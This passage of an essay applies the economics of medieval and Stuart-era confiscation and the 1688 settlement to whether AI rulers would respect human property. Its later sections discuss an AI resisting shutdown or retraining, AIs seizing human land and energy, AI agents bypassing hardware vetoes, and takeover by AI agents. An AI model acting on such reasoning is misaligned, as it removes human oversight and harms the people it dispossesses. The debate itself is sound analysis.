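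δ ≥ (100 − 10)/(100 − 8) ≈ 0.98.

A ruler with a discount factor of 0.95 used to spare the merchants, and still values their future customs payments at 200. But seizing their goods is now worth 252, which is 100 from the seizure plus 152 in customs from the foreigners, so the ruler does better by seizing them.

North and Weingast cite Veitch's *Repudiations and Confiscations by the Medieval State* (1986) for the view that medieval kings turned on their lenders when a more plentiful source of funds appeared. For example, Edward I expelled England's Jews in 1290, after Italian bankers had become established there, and Philip IV began destroying the Knights Templar in France in 1307.

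England had perhaps 3,000 to 5,000 Jews in the mid-thirteenth century. They could charge interest on loans, which the Church forbade Christians to do, but the Crown barred them from most other business with Christians. The usual rate was about 43 per cent a year. Kings protected this lending and taxed it. In the later twelfth century it brought the Crown about £3,000 a year, by one estimate a seventh of its revenue, though that share is probably too high. In 1190 a mob in York massacred the city's Jews, apparently to burn the records of what the mob's members owed. The Crown then had copies of all Jewish loan records kept in locked chests. *The political economy of expulsion* (Koyama 2010) explains that this made debts easier to collect and also showed the king exactly how much each lender had.

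*Confiscation by the Ruler* (Barzel 1992) argues that the king earned more by taxing Jewish lenders than he would have by taking everything they had at once. If he seized a loan, he could demand repayment but could not go on charging interest, because the ban on usury applied to him too. Veitch had reasoned that a king would keep his word to lenders for as long as he expected to borrow more than he paid in interest. Barzel objects that no lender could stay in business on those terms, and thinks the tax on the Jews' loans to other people protected them instead.

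Italian lenders began operating in England in 1223 and were prominent by the middle of the century. In 1239 Henry III demanded a third of the Jews' movable property, and over the next two decades his taxes ruined them. Veitch cites a rough estimate that the Jews' total wealth in the 1270s was no more than £6,000. By then, Italian merchants were buying more than £23,000 worth of English wool in a typical year, and the Riccardi, a firm from Lucca, were Edward I's bankers.

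The order of events fits Veitch's explanation, but war also explains some of the taxation. King John assessed a tax of £44,000 on the Jews in 1211, before the Italians had much business in England, to pay for campaigns in Wales and France. Koyama links the heavy taxes of the 1240s to Henry III's failed wars in France and his support for the Pope's wars against the Emperor. In *A Pound of Flesh for the King*, Garcia (2016) proposes that the nobility had once limited how much the king could profit from loans that fell into his hands, and that the Jews became more vulnerable because those limits lapsed. Barzel calls his own evidence "rather spotty".

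The arrival of a substitute does less to explain the expulsion itself, since there was so little left to take from the Jews. Historians have usually blamed greed or bigotry, but Koyama points out that bigotry cannot account for the date and that Edward gained little directly. Ovrut's *Edward I and the Expulsion of the Jews* treats it as a deliberate political act by an ambitious government. Parliament granted Edward a tax at the time that raised about £116,000. If the expulsion helped him to get it, as some historians believe, then the Jews' enemies in effect paid the king to remove them. The Jews, who by then were worth only a few hundred pounds a year to him, could not match that sum.

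The Italians were not safe either. Edward seized the Riccardi's assets in 1294, when he needed money for a war with France and they could not provide it. *Banishing Usury* (Dorin, 2015) recounts how, from the mid-thirteenth century, rulers across western Europe repeatedly expelled foreign moneylenders, most of them Christians from northern Italy.

*Jewish Communities, Conditional Toleration, and Rent-Seeking* (Johnson and Koyama, 2019) describes how soldiers and bailiffs surrounded every Jewish home in France on the morning of 22 July 1306. Fifteen months later, Philip IV had the Templars arrested, a crusading order that had become a major lender in France. Barzel notes that Philip attacked both groups after Italians had taken a leading role in French finance. Philip also needed money after years of war, but he did not keep most of the Templars' land. The Pope dissolved the order in 1312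 and gave its property to the Knights Hospitaller, who agreed to pay the French Crown 200,000 livres in compensation. Some historians think that Philip sincerely believed the charges of heresy. The order had also lost much of its purpose in 1291, when the last major crusader stronghold in the Holy Land fell. The Italians' role in finance helps explain why Philip could manage without the Templars, but not why he acted in 1307.

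### Cold summers and persecution

Individual cases like these can be explained in many ways. Anderson, Johnson and Koyama (2013), in *From the Persecuting to the Protective State*, looked for a pattern across Europe between 1100 and 1800. The 2017 version in the *Economic Journal* covers 1,366 persecutions of Jews, including expulsions and mob violence, in 936 cities. They compared these with estimated temperatures in each growing season. A cold season meant a poor harvest, and Jews could not have caused the cold.

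A growing season one standard deviation colder raised the chance that a city would persecute its Jews by 0.5 to 1 percentage points, from a baseline of about 2%, so the risk rose by a quarter to a half. The effect was strongest where the soil was poor or the state was weak.

The study doesn't measure how much each ruler needed Jewish lenders, so it can't test Veitch's explanation directly. It does show how much the safety of a useful but powerless minority depended on how well other people were doing. A bad harvest reduced a ruler's income and made his need for money more urgent. It also made debtors angrier with their creditors, and a weak ruler might give in to them even if he preferred to keep the lenders.

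### Trade as a reason for AIs to spare humans

*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein 2026) argues that trade could also keep the peace between humans and AIs, if the law allowed AIs to trade on their own account. At present, no AI can trade or own property in its own name, and AI systems are the property of the companies that make them. Idaho ruled out legal personhood for AI in 2022, and Utah did so in 2024. A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 would expressly bar AI systems from owning property. An AI agent may hold the password to a cryptocurrency wallet, but it does not own the contents, which the agent's owner can lawfully take at any time.

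Salib and Goldstein think that this legal position pushes humans and AIs towards conflict. A company has good reason to shut down or retrain an AI whose goals differ from its own, and an AI that cares about its goals has reason to prevent this. They model this as a game in which each side either attacks the other or leaves it alone. Switching off or retraining the AI counts as an attack by humans.

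| | AIs attack | AIs leave humans alone |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans attack** | 1,000 each | humans 5,000, AIs 0 |
| **Humans leave AIs alone** | humans 0, AIs 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and get 1,000 when they could have had 3,000. A treaty would not help, because no court would be left to enforce it after a successful attack. A simple right not to be shut down would not help either, because humans would have too much to gain by revoking it later.

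But courts can enforce small bargains, such as an AI designing a vaccine in return for computing time. So Salib and Goldstein would give AIs the right to make contracts, to own what they earn and to sue anyone who damages them or their property. In their example, each side gains 3 from every round of trade. After 1,667 rounds it has gained 5,001, more than the 5,000 it would gain from a successful surprise attack. Peace then becomes a stable outcome, though mutual attack remains one too, because neither side wants to be caught unprepared. Salib and Goldstein suggest granting the rights early, as a sign that humans mean to cooperate.

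The calculation leaves out discounting, which the paper says would just increase the number of rounds needed. But with discounting, even endless trade has a limited value, 3/(1−δ), where δ is the discount factor per round. To reach 5,000, δ has to be at least 0.9994. At 0.999, all future trade is worth only 3,000, so no number of rounds is enough. How demanding this is depends on how often the two sides trade. An AI needs to value next year at only about 80 per cent of this year if there is one round a day, but at more than 99 per cent if there is one a month.

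Salib and Goldstein are mainly concerned with AIs of moderate power, which could hurt humans but only at serious risk to themselves. If AI agents already ruled, they would also control the courts, and the proposed rights, which protect AIs from humans, would no longer help. Human owners would need AI judges to enforce contracts against AI soldiers, and the judges would do so only if the AIs still gained from trading with humans.

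### Whether human labour would pay for its upkeep

Salib and Goldstein accept that their argument fails in the long run unless AIs keep wanting human labour. Humans could also sell land or computers, but only until the AIs had bought them. Salib and Goldstein think AIs might want human labour even after becoming better than humans at every job, because of comparative advantage. A tax lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour could do her own tax return in half an hour, but she would lose $500 in fees. She does better to pay an accountant $300, even though the accountant takes twice as long.

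An AI short of computer chips might likewise pay humans to maintain its servers and save its computing time for something more valuable. But Salib and Goldstein recognise that this depends on what the AI is short of. Humans don't need chips to work, but they do need energy. If energy is scarce, an AI that can do the same work with less of it has no reason to hire humans, and has a reason to take the energy they use. Salib and Goldstein hope that advanced AIs would solve an energy shortage, perhaps with fusion reactors.

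Comparative advantage shows that two parties can gain by trading what they have, but not that either would gain more by trading than by taking what the other has. Suppose a human technician's work is worth 3 a day to an AI, and the land and power that support the technician would be worth 5 a day to it in some other use. If the AI can't take the land and power, it gains by hiring the technician for anything less than 3. But it does better to take them if it can, because it gets 5 and loses only work worth 3. Caring about the long run doesn't change this, because the AI comes out ahead every day. The wage might also be too low for a technician who owns nothing to live on.

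A human worker's upkeep could be quite large. The world has about a fifth of a hectare of cropland per person. In a sunny place, a solar farm of that size might produce 20 kilowatts on average, enough for about two dozen data-centre chips that use 700 watts each. If AIs were short of land or power, they would gain from keeping a human worker only if the worker was worth more to them than all those chips. After the tractor arrived, horses could still do some jobs, but few of those jobs earned enough to cover their feed. The number of horses and mules in the United States fell from about 26 million around 1915 to about 3 million by 1960.

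Even if human labour did cover its upkeep, it would protect workers better than owners. A technician whose shares the AIs confiscate still has to earn a living, and might work longer hours. The Crown needed Jewish lenders to keep some of their capital because they could not lend without it, but a technician can repair servers without owning shares. Rulers can also force people to provide what they need, as the Stuart kings did with forced loans. Assadi's argument for AI property rights avoids these difficulties because it doesn't depend on human labour.

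Human workers would also face the same problem as the medieval merchants, on a larger scale. Salib and Goldstein treat humanity as a single player, but an AI employer would deal with billions of people, any one of whom it could replace. To bargain together, they would need an organisation that could call a strike and stop its members from accepting private offers. The merchant guilds had their headquarters in Genoa or Lübeck, beyond the reach of the rulers they were punishing. If AI agents ruled everywhere, a human guild would have no such place to operate from.

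## North and Weingast on binding the ruler in England after 1688

The merchant guilds operated from cities outside the control of the rulers they punished, but English landowners and merchants of the seventeenth century had to restrain a king from within his own territory. In 1688 and 1689 they replaced him, and their representatives in Parliament took a larger share in government. North and Weingast argue that this made the Crown's promises believable.

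### Why war ruins a king's credit

Suppose a king owes his lenders D, and being able to borrow again is worth b to him in every later year. If default would end his credit, he repays as long as

δb/(1−δ) ≥ D.

Suppose that in peacetime the ruler owes 100, b is 20 and his discount factor is 0.9. Future credit is worth 180 to him, so he repays. Then a war goes badly. He has borrowed another 100 to pay for it, and a one-in-five chance of losing his throne within the year cuts his effective discount factor to 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. Future credit is now worth only about 51 to him, and he owes 200. War also makes the next loan more useful, but b would have to rise almost fourfold, to about 78, before he would repay.

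Cautious lenders won't lend the king money in peacetime if they expect him to refuse to repay it in wartime. North and Weingast saw constraints on the king as a supplement to his reputation for repaying, and that reputation may work well enough in peaceful years.

### The Stuarts as borrowers

The Stuarts came to the English throne in 1603 and inherited debts from Elizabeth I's war with Spain. Monarchs had to pay for ordinary government out of their own income, much of it rent from Crown lands. Elizabeth had sold a quarter of those lands, James I sold another quarter and Charles I sold the rest. Each sale paid some immediate bills but permanently lowered the Crown's income. In 1617 the Crown took in about £450,000 and spent £486,000.

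Parliament demanded limits on the king's power in return for granting taxes, so the Stuarts looked for money elsewhere. In 1617 James forced lenders in London to advance him nearly £100,000 for one year at 10 per cent. When the year ended, he paid the interest but kept the principal and demanded a renewal. He then paid no interest for several years, and the lenders did not get their money back until 1628. When Charles demanded another forced loan in 1626, his officials imprisoned some of the leading refusers and pressed others into military service abroad.

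The Crown also cheated people without openly breaking a contract. James offered the title of baronet for £1,095 and promised to sell only a fixed number. He then sold more, and by 1622 the price had fallen to £220. The early buyers kept their titles, but the titles lost most of their value. *Sovereign credibility and public revenue*, a book chapter on how rulers make promises believable, uses this case to explain that a ruler can erode a promise as well as revise it.

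The courts gave little protection. The king could dismiss judges at will, and the Stuarts removed two chief justices, Coke and Crew, for ruling against the Crown. A royal court called the Star Chamber could reverse other courts' judgments. In 1640 the government seized £130,000 of bullion that merchants had left in the Tower of London for safety, and many of them went bankrupt.

Parliament abolished the Star Chamber in 1641 and then defeated Charles I in a civil war. The winners executed him in 1649, but their attempts to govern without a king failed, and his son Charles II took the throne in 1660. In 1672 Charles II stopped payment on more than a million pounds of short-term debt. This became known as the Stop of the Exchequer, after the royal treasury. He gave the lenders long-term claims instead, and much of the interest on these was still unpaid in 1688. Cox (2012), in *Was the Glorious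 Revolution a Constitutional Watershed?*, notes that the king defaulted only on debts he had taken on by himself. Lenders remembered that he had kept honouring the loans Parliament had authorised.

### What Parliament gained and what the Crown got in return

The next king, James II, turned even on his own supporters, who joined his opponents in removing him. William of Orange, the Dutch leader married to James's daughter Mary, landed with an army in 1688. Parliament offered the couple the throne the following year. The English call these events the Glorious Revolution.

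North and Weingast describe several new limits on the Crown that supported one another. Only Parliament could raise new taxes, and it could check how the Crown spent the money. The Crown could no longer change the terms of a loan or make law without Parliament's consent. Judges kept their posts unless a court convicted them of a crime or both houses of Parliament voted to remove them. The king also faced the threat of removal, since two kings had lost the throne within forty years.

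Parliament in turn agreed to vote enough tax to pay for the government. The revenue took away much of the Crown's motive for seizing property and let William fight Louis XIV of France, which he badly wanted to do. North and Weingast call the arrangement self-enforcing because William could expect more money and a safer throne by keeping to it than by breaking it.

The Bank of England gave the Crown another reason not to default. In 1694 the government needed £1.2 million and invited the lenders to form a bank. They subscribed a third of the money on the first day and all of it within about ten days. The Bank handled the government's loan accounts and could not lend to the Crown without Parliament's consent. If the Crown had stopped paying interest on its old loans, the Bank would have had to stop payment at once, and the Crown would also have lost access to the new loan. Because one institution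 handled so much of the lending, a default would have set off something like an embargo automatically, whereas a medieval guild had to persuade hundreds of merchants to join an embargo and stay in it.

### Why Parliament did not become the new expropriator

Members of Parliament were no more virtuous than the king, so North and Weingast had to explain why they did not start seizing property themselves. Part of the reason is that no single group could act alone. Only the Crown could propose spending, only the House of Commons could grant the money, and the House of Lords had to agree. A faction that wanted a favour at other people's expense had to win over all three, and the independent courts might still block it. The royal offices that had once enforced monopolies and seizures were gone, and many interests would have fought any attempt to rebuild them. North and Weingast add that the Whigs,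 the party closest to merchants and financiers, wanted a government that left business alone.

Pincus and Robinson, in *What Really Happened During the Glorious Revolution?*, reject that picture of the Whigs. In their account, the Whigs wanted a large, active state, run by Whigs, to fight France and promote manufacturing. They created the Bank against stiff opposition from the Tories, the party closer to the landowners. Yearly tax revenue roughly doubled during William's first war.

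Parliament also changed property rights far more often than the Stuarts had. *1688 and all that* (Hodgson 2016) cites the historian Julian Hoppit's count of more than 5,200 acts passed between 1750 and 1830 that reorganised up to 6.8 million acres, about a fifth of England. Many of these acts enclosed common land, on which villagers had shared rights to graze animals or gather wood. Many owners and users got compensation, but villagers often disputed the new terms. Parliament protected the property of people who had a voice in it well, but could endanger the rights of those without one. Only about one man in ten could vote before 1832.

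### More debt at lower interest

North and Weingast took their main evidence from government borrowing. The Crown owed about £1 million in 1688, or 2 to 3 per cent of national income, and paid from 6 to 30 per cent on small short-term loans. The Dutch government, by contrast, could borrow £5 million for long periods at 4 per cent. By 1697 the English debt had reached £16.7 million, about 40 per cent of national income, and by 1720 it was £54 million. The interest rate on new long-term loans fell from 14 per cent in 1693 to between 6 and 8 per cent later in the decade, and to 3 per cent in the 1730s. The government did not inflate the debt away, since consumer prices were slightly lower in 1750 than in 1688. North and Weingast reasoned that lenders must have thought default much less likely if they supplied so much more money at lower rates.

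The fall in interest rates is the weaker half of this evidence. Sussman and Yafeh (2006), in *Institutional Reforms, Financial Development and Sovereign Debt*, found that British rates stayed high and volatile for four decades after 1688, partly because of wars and political instability. British rates also moved together with Dutch rates, which the English constitution can hardly explain, and countries that protected property less well borrowed just as cheaply.

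Interest rates had also been falling long before the Revolution. Sussman (2022), in *Financial Developments in London in the Seventeenth Century*, used account books to work out the interest that the Corporation of London, the city's government, paid between 1638 and 1683. Rates in London fell by 3.5 percentage points over the century, and by 1680 the Corporation was briefly paying 4 per cent, about the same as borrowers in Amsterdam. After 1688 the gap between the two cities' rates reopened and lasted until the 1730s. The 14 per cent rate of 1693 thus partly reflected a new kind of loan made during a large war, so the later fall looks more impressive than it was.

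The rise in lending is harder to explain away. In the model of the king and his lenders, a lender who fears default and raises the interest rate also raises D, the amount the king must repay, which makes default more tempting. Lending less is safer. Pincus and Robinson argue that lenders limited how much they lent the Stuarts for this reason, and that interest rates are therefore a "red herring". If the king becomes more trustworthy, he can borrow more, and the rate need not change. Cox agrees that lenders would respond mainly by limiting the amount, though he thinks rates would also move somewhat. Before 1693, the Crown had no long-term funded debt (debt with tax revenue set aside to pay for it). By 1715 it had nearly £30 million, in constant prices.

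War raised the government's demand for loans, so lenders' trust doesn't fully explain the growth of the debt. But the Stuarts had also been desperate for money, and lenders had not offered them nearly as much.

### Was private property already safe?

North and Weingast also made the broader claim that the settlement secured private property in general. The economic historian Gregory Clark tested this in 1996 using the returns on assets that English charities held between 1540 and 1837, including land, houses and private loans. If investors can earn 5 per cent on a safe asset and think a farm has a 2 per cent chance of confiscation each year, they will want about 7 per cent from the farm. Once the danger passes, the return should fall back towards 5 per cent. Clark found no such fall after 1688.

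Cox objects that a king looking for money would probably have taken from charities last, so we can learn little from their assets about riskier kinds of property. The objection is reasonable, but other evidence supports the same conclusion as Clark's. If Londoners in 1680 had feared that the king might seize their savings, the Corporation could hardly have borrowed from them at 4 per cent.

Hodgson thinks that wealthy English owners had been fairly secure since the thirteenth century. Kings did seize property, as when Henry VIII took the monasteries' land between 1536 and 1541, but less often than rulers in much of continental Europe. In Hodgson's view, landowners had a different problem. Family settlements bound many estates to pass intact to the next heir, whose claim was also secure, so the present holder could not easily sell the land or borrow against it.

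*Sovereign credibility and public revenue* also accepts that rights to land in England were credible well before 1688. It explains the difference by arguing that commitment is specific to each promise, so a government can reliably keep some promises and break others. The Stuarts could leave most farms alone and still be dangerous to a banker who had lent them money.

Some investors did benefit outside the loan market. Before 1688, both the king and Parliament sold rights to build roads and improve rivers, and someone who bought a right from one could find that the other had sold a competing right. Afterwards, only Parliament sold these rights. Cox cites the economic historian Dan Bogart's finding that investors completed about as much work on roads and rivers in the 15 years from 1695 to 1709 as in the 85 years before the Revolution.

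The evidence thus supports a narrower claim than North and Weingast made. The settlement made the government's promises more believable, above all to lenders, but it added little to the security of ordinary land and houses, which was already good.

### Law, party and money

Pincus and Robinson also doubt that new laws restrained the king. A fourteenth-century statute of Edward III had already called for a parliament every year. Parliament had audited royal spending before, and had abolished the Star Chamber almost fifty years earlier. Charles I's execution was at least as clear a warning to kings as James II's flight. They conclude that the important changes were in practice. Parliament now met every year, and its average session passed more than twice as many laws as before.

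They attribute much of this to the Whigs. William sympathised with the Tories on most questions, but only the Whigs were willing and able to pay for the war he wanted. The political scientist David Stasavage similarly argues that rates on government debt improved once a stable majority friendly to creditors controlled Parliament. When the Tories took office in 1710, Whig financiers refused to lend to them and set off an international financial crisis. Parliament's legal powers had not changed, so lenders evidently cared about which party would use them.

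Cox replies that the law did change, in ways both sides had overlooked. The Bill of Rights of 1689 made it illegal for the Crown to collect a tax for longer than Parliament had granted it. Parliament then kept its grants short. James II had received most of his revenue for life, but William got the customs duties for six months, then another six months, then a year.

Cox measures the effect as the share of royal income that Parliament could cut off. If T is income that will lapse in n years unless Parliament renews it, P is permanent income and r is the interest rate, the share is

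T(1+r)⁻ⁿ/(P+T).

William and Mary received about £2.9 million a year, of which Cox counts £0.7 million as permanent. The other £2.2 million could lapse within a year. Discounted at 10 per cent, it was worth £2.0 million, or 69 per cent of their annual income. The same share for James II was 7 per cent.

Parliament also used this hold over the king to gain control of new borrowing. William resisted until 1693, when he urgently needed money for the war and his grant of the customs was about to run out. Parliament later used the same hold to make him drop ministers it disliked. Cox thinks this power over ministers mattered much more than the threat of dethroning him. Removing a king could start a civil war, and cutting off his money could lose a battle, but dismissing a minister did little enough harm that Parliament could threaten it often and be believed.

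Cox explains better than Pincus and Robinson why the king kept obeying year after year. Pincus and Robinson admit that what made the new institutions self-enforcing still needs much research. The role of the Whigs helps explain why Parliament used its powers in the lenders' favour.

### Could humans hold the same powers over AI rulers?

North and Weingast wrote about kings, but each part of their settlement has a possible counterpart under AI rulers.

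Human owners might begin by asking for a veto over changes to property law. Parliament's veto worked only when the people carrying out royal orders respected it. Charles I, for example, kept collecting customs duties that Parliament had not granted. A human assembly's veto would likewise work only if the AI agents running the land registry, the banks and the police refused any order that lacked human consent. Humans could try to build the veto into hardware that accepts certain commands only if a human supplies a secret key. That would be harder to ignore than a statute, but AI agents that design and build the next generation of machines could leave out this check.

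A veto over confiscation also wouldn't solve the baronets' problem. Suppose humans own all 1,000 shares in a company, and its AI managers issue 9,000 new shares to themselves for nothing. Each human still has as many shares as before, but together the humans now own only a tenth of the company. Humans would need a veto over every way of eroding a claim, because the AI agents could use any one that the humans had missed.

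A veto also can't make anyone act. Cox points out that when the tax set aside for a loan brought in too little, either the king or Parliament could cause a partial default by refusing to approve a new tax. Passive owners would need AI agents to keep paying dividends and evicting squatters, which a veto couldn't force them to do.

The threat of removal depends on having the force to carry it out. North and Weingast doubt that the king's opponents could have won in the 1640s if he had had a standing army to put down the first uprising. In 1688, by Hodgson's account, William brought 500 ships and 20,000 trained soldiers. Humans might find a similar ally in a rival group of AI agents. They would then have a new ruler with its own army, as the English did, but Parliament could control William afterwards because he needed its money. A demand to replace one offending agent, like Parliament's demands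 to replace ministers, would be more believable than a threat to shut down all of them, but it too would work only if humans had something to withhold.

This makes the purse the most important of the four powers. While AI agents depended on chips or electricity that humans controlled, humans could grant the supply for six months at a time, as Parliament did with the customs. The agents would have good reason to seek their own supply. Charles I nearly achieved financial independence in the 1630s, when new customs duties almost paid for his government without Parliament. James II hoped to achieve it with revenue from a reorganised overseas empire. Agents that did nearly all productive work would already have the independent income these kings wanted, unless humans kept control of something the agents could neither make nor seize.

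Courts would not make up for humans' loss of control over public money, since AI agents would have to enforce any judgment against other AI agents. The agents might well want impartial courts for their own disputes, since they would own things and trade with one another. But such courts would help humans only if the law still recognised human claims. English villagers had independent judges and still lost their common rights, because acts of Parliament legally removed them.

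### Being able to promise and having a reason to

AI agents may be much better than kings at making binding promises. Nobody could inspect a king's intentions, and he could always change his mind. An AI agent might let others examine its code, or hand assets to a program that neither it nor its successors could alter. If these methods work, AI agents could borrow from one another far more easily than the Stuarts borrowed from London.

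That ability gives AI rulers no reason to bind themselves to humans. William accepted limits because he got a great deal in return. Tax receipts averaged £1.53 million a year between 1665 and 1685, then more than doubled by 1695 and tripled by 1700. A passive owner has nothing similar to offer, because the only valuable thing they have is the asset itself, which AI rulers can already take.

Humans would have more to offer earlier, while they still controlled the chips, the power stations or the right to switch an AI system off. An AI that could bind itself might then gain its freedom in exchange for a promise to respect human property later. No English king could have made such a bargain, because his promises were credible only while Parliament could punish him. Departing rulers have sometimes sought similar protection by writing it into a constitution before they gave up power.

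The promise would have to hold after humans lost the power they had used to obtain it, and it would have to bind AI agents that did not exist when it was made. Those agents might have centuries to look for a way around it. Before giving up control, humans would also need to know that the promise was binding. If they could not read the code themselves, they would have to trust another AI's assessment.

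## Owners who defend each other for fear of being next

People who can't stop a ruler from taking their house may still keep it if someone stronger would resist on their behalf. Stronger owners might do so out of sympathy, or because they fear that a ruler who gets away with taking one family's land will take theirs next. This fear may be the best hope for passive human owners under AI rulers, because it doesn't depend on humans producing, lending or withholding anything. But some of the powerful agents would have to believe that they could be next.

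### A ruler who needs only one of two groups

*The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law* (Weingast 1997) treats the defence of rights as a coordination problem among citizens. A ruler who needs the support of only one of two groups can rob the other, unless both resist whenever he robs either.

In an invented example, a northern and a southern group each earn 10 a year, and the ruler gets 4 in ordinary taxes. He tries to take another 4 from the southerners and offers the northerners 1 of it if they don't resist. Resisting costs a group 1. If both groups resist, the ruler falls and the southerners keep their property. If only one resists, the ruler survives and takes the money anyway.

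| | South resists | South gives in |
|---|---|---|
| **North resists** | North 9, South 9, and the ruler falls | North 9, South 6 |
| **North stays out** | North 11, South 5 | North 11, South 6 |

If this year were all that mattered, the northerners would stay out, because staying out gets them 11 instead of 9 whatever the southerners do. The southerners would then give in, since fighting alone would leave them 1 worse off.

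Later years can change the northerners' minds. Suppose both groups expect their alliance to last as long as neither deserts the other. If one does, they expect the ruler to take 4 a year from each of them from then on, with nobody resisting. By staying out, the northerners gain 2 this year and lose 4 in every later year. If δ is their discount factor, they resist as long as

4δ/(1−δ) ≥ 2,

which holds whenever δ is at least one third. A ruler who foresees this leaves both groups alone, because an attempted robbery would cost him his throne. Rights are then self-enforcing, and nobody actually has to fight.

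But the same people can end up in a much worse arrangement. If the northerners expect the ruler to go on robbing only the southerners, they can get 11 a year by staying out. The southerners expect no help, so they give in and get 6. Neither group can do better by changing its behaviour alone, and the ruler gets 7 a year instead of 4.

What the northerners believe about their own safety decides which of these happens. Let q be the chance that, if they stay out, the ruler will rob them too from next year on. Otherwise they keep their extra 1 a year. They resist if

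δ/(1−δ) × [4q − (1−q)] ≥ 2.

At δ = 0.9, q has to be at least 24 per cent. If q is below 20 per cent, even a perfectly patient group stays out, because it expects to profit from the robbery every year.

### Agreeing on where the line is

Groups willing to defend each other still have to agree on when to do it. The northerners may think a new tax on the south is fair, or may be unsure whether the southerners will fight. The economist Thomas Schelling used the term "focal point" for a choice that people can settle on without consulting each other, because each expects the others to pick it. A well-known rule can be a focal point for resistance. "No new taxes without Parliament's consent" works better than "no unjust taxes", because both groups can see when the king has broken it, and each knows that the other can too.

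Hadfield and Weingast worked out what such a rule must be like when no police enforce it. In their model, a seller deals with two buyers and can cheat either one. Only a boycott by both buyers hurts him enough to stop him. But each buyer has her own private idea of what counts as cheating, so she can't tell when the other will join in. A public institution can solve this by declaring which acts count. In medieval Iceland, which had no state police, an official called the Law Speaker settled what the law was.

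A buyer will give up her own purchases to boycott a seller who wronged somebody else only if she expects the same rules to protect her later. Hadfield and Weingast infer that the rules must be public, clear, stable and general, and that buyers must be able to bring new evidence and arguments. Even slight ambiguity can weaken a boycott, because a buyer who is fairly sure how the institution will rule may still refuse to join if she doubts that the other buyer has read the rules the same way.

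The rules also have to serve both buyers, because the boycott fails if either one drops out. Hadfield and Weingast call this universality, but in a footnote they limit it to the people whose help is essential to enforcement. The rules don't have to protect a third buyer whose absence the seller wouldn't notice. AI agents could therefore have a stable legal order among themselves, with clear rules and impartial judges, that left humans out.

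The people who carry out a ruler's orders face a coordination problem of their own. Dragu and Polborn, in *The Administrative Foundation of the Rule of Law*, model soldiers and officials whom a ruler orders to break the law. Each official decides how much effort e to put in, and faces an expected punishment of

T(ē) × K(e).

K is the penalty, which rises with the official's own effort. T is the chance that the ruler falls and somebody later holds the official to account, and it shrinks as the average effort of all the officials, ē, rises. Obeying is fairly safe if the other officials obey, since the ruler will probably survive, but if they hold back, the ruler may well fall and the one eager official could go to prison. A well-known law can then restrain the ruler by leading each official to expect the others to hold back. The punishment may come late, as in Chile and Argentina, where courts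 began convicting hundreds of officials more than twenty years after the dictatorships ended. AI soldiers ordered to seize human property would have this reason to refuse only if they thought a later ruler might punish them for obeying.

A ruler may even want his supporters to be able to act together against him. Myerson found that a ruler can recruit more supporters by organising them into a court that could bring him down if he cheated its members. The members have a reason to watch how he treats each of them, but the court does not protect people outside it.

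### James II and the Tories

In the 1680s, Charles II made English towns surrender their charters and issued new ones that he used to push Whigs out of local government. The Tories mostly went along because they took over many of the Whigs' offices. When his brother James II called a parliament in 1685, fewer than 60 Whigs sat in a House of Commons of more than 500.

James then turned on the Tories, dismissing many of them from county and town offices to make room for Catholics and for Protestants outside the Church of England. In 1687 his commissioners expelled 25 fellows of Magdalen College, Oxford, who had refused to accept his choice of president. The fellows regarded their posts as property the king had no right to take. In June 1688, seven leading men, Whigs and Tories among them, invited William of Orange to intervene, and by the end of the year James had fled.

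Weingast applies the theory to these events, which fit it well. In the example, when the ruler takes 4 from both groups at once, each has 6 left if neither resists and 9 if both do. In that case, a group that expects the other to resist gains by resisting too, even if it cares only about this year. The Bill of Rights of 1689 then listed James's wrongs, which gave both parties a common set of acts to resist in future.

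Property was only part of the quarrel, though. James was a Catholic, and the birth of his son in June 1688 meant that another Catholic would probably succeed him. Koyama (2026), in *Political and Institutional Development in England*, uses data on 750 members of Parliament from after 1660 to study how elite coalitions formed and broke apart over the issues behind the Civil War and the Revolution. Koyama concludes that the settlement's main achievement was a solid coalition of elites with fairly settled views on those issues, more than the security of property rights.

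The episode is also less reassuring for a weak minority than it first appears. Charles's attack on the Whigs should have shown the Tories what a king could do to them, yet they helped him. They joined the Whigs only after James began attacking the Tories too.

### Alaska and War Communism

Assadi, who works for a company that sells training environments to AI developers, thinks fear of being next could protect even people who have no power. Like Salib and Goldstein, he would let AIs earn wages, make contracts and own things, at least once they have lasting goals. They would then have property of their own, and would hesitate to rob even humans who were no use to them, because robbery would damage the system that protects what they own.

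Assadi's main example is Alaska, where property, excluding federal land, is worth about $1 trillion. The other 49 states could amend the Constitution to strip Alaskans of their rights, and could easily win a war against them. Assadi thinks they hold back partly out of affection for Alaskans, but mainly because seizing Alaska would make everyone else trust their own property rights less. Each American would gain about $3,000 from the seizure. Since Americans own roughly $500,000 each on average, an extra 1 per cent risk of losing it all would mean an expected loss of $5,000 for the average person, more than their share of Alaska.

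Assadi also describes a government that did attack property in general. Under War Communism, from 1918 to 1921, the Bolsheviks nationalised Russian industry without compensation, requisitioned peasants' crops and abolished private trade. By Assadi's figures, industrial output fell by 80 per cent, urban wages by about two thirds and the grain harvest by 40 per cent. Moscow and Petrograd lost almost 60 per cent of their people. Lenin retreated from the policy within a few years.

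Two wars caused some of that collapse. Much of the rest happened because farmers had their crops taken and so had less reason to plant. We can learn little from that about taking shares from people who do no work. Alaska isn't a close match either. Alaskans work, vote and serve in the army like other Americans, so if they lost their rights, it would be hard to explain why Montanans had kept theirs. Assadi's case for passive owners has to rest on how much robbing them would alarm others.

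In his view, that alarm doesn't depend on AIs liking humans, trading with them or sharing their instincts. He points out that property isn't much of a human instinct. Many hunter-gatherer groups made skilled hunters share their kills, and sometimes murdered those who refused. Large societies respect property because it solves a coordination problem, and Assadi expects AIs to have the same problem. They would enter the human economy gradually, while they still needed human partners, and accumulate savings under human law. By the time human labour became worthless, the existing property system would be what owners coordinated around, and replacing it would be risky for everyone who owned anything.

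Assadi alludes to the lines by Martin Niemöller, a German pastor, about staying silent when "they" came for others. Niemöller supported Hitler at first, but turned against the regime when it began to target Christians of Jewish descent, including members of his own congregation. Assadi draws the lesson that people protect themselves by not violating the rights of others. But Niemöller, like the Tories, learned it late, and fear of being next protects the first victims only if other people feel it in time.

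### Agents that expect to become useless

Daniel Filan, who interviewed Assadi for the podcast AXRP in February 2026, doubted that AIs would feel this fear at all. Societies protect property largely because owners would otherwise stop doing useful things. If humans did nothing useful, AIs could draw an obvious line between owners who work and owners who don't, and no working AI would need to fear being next.

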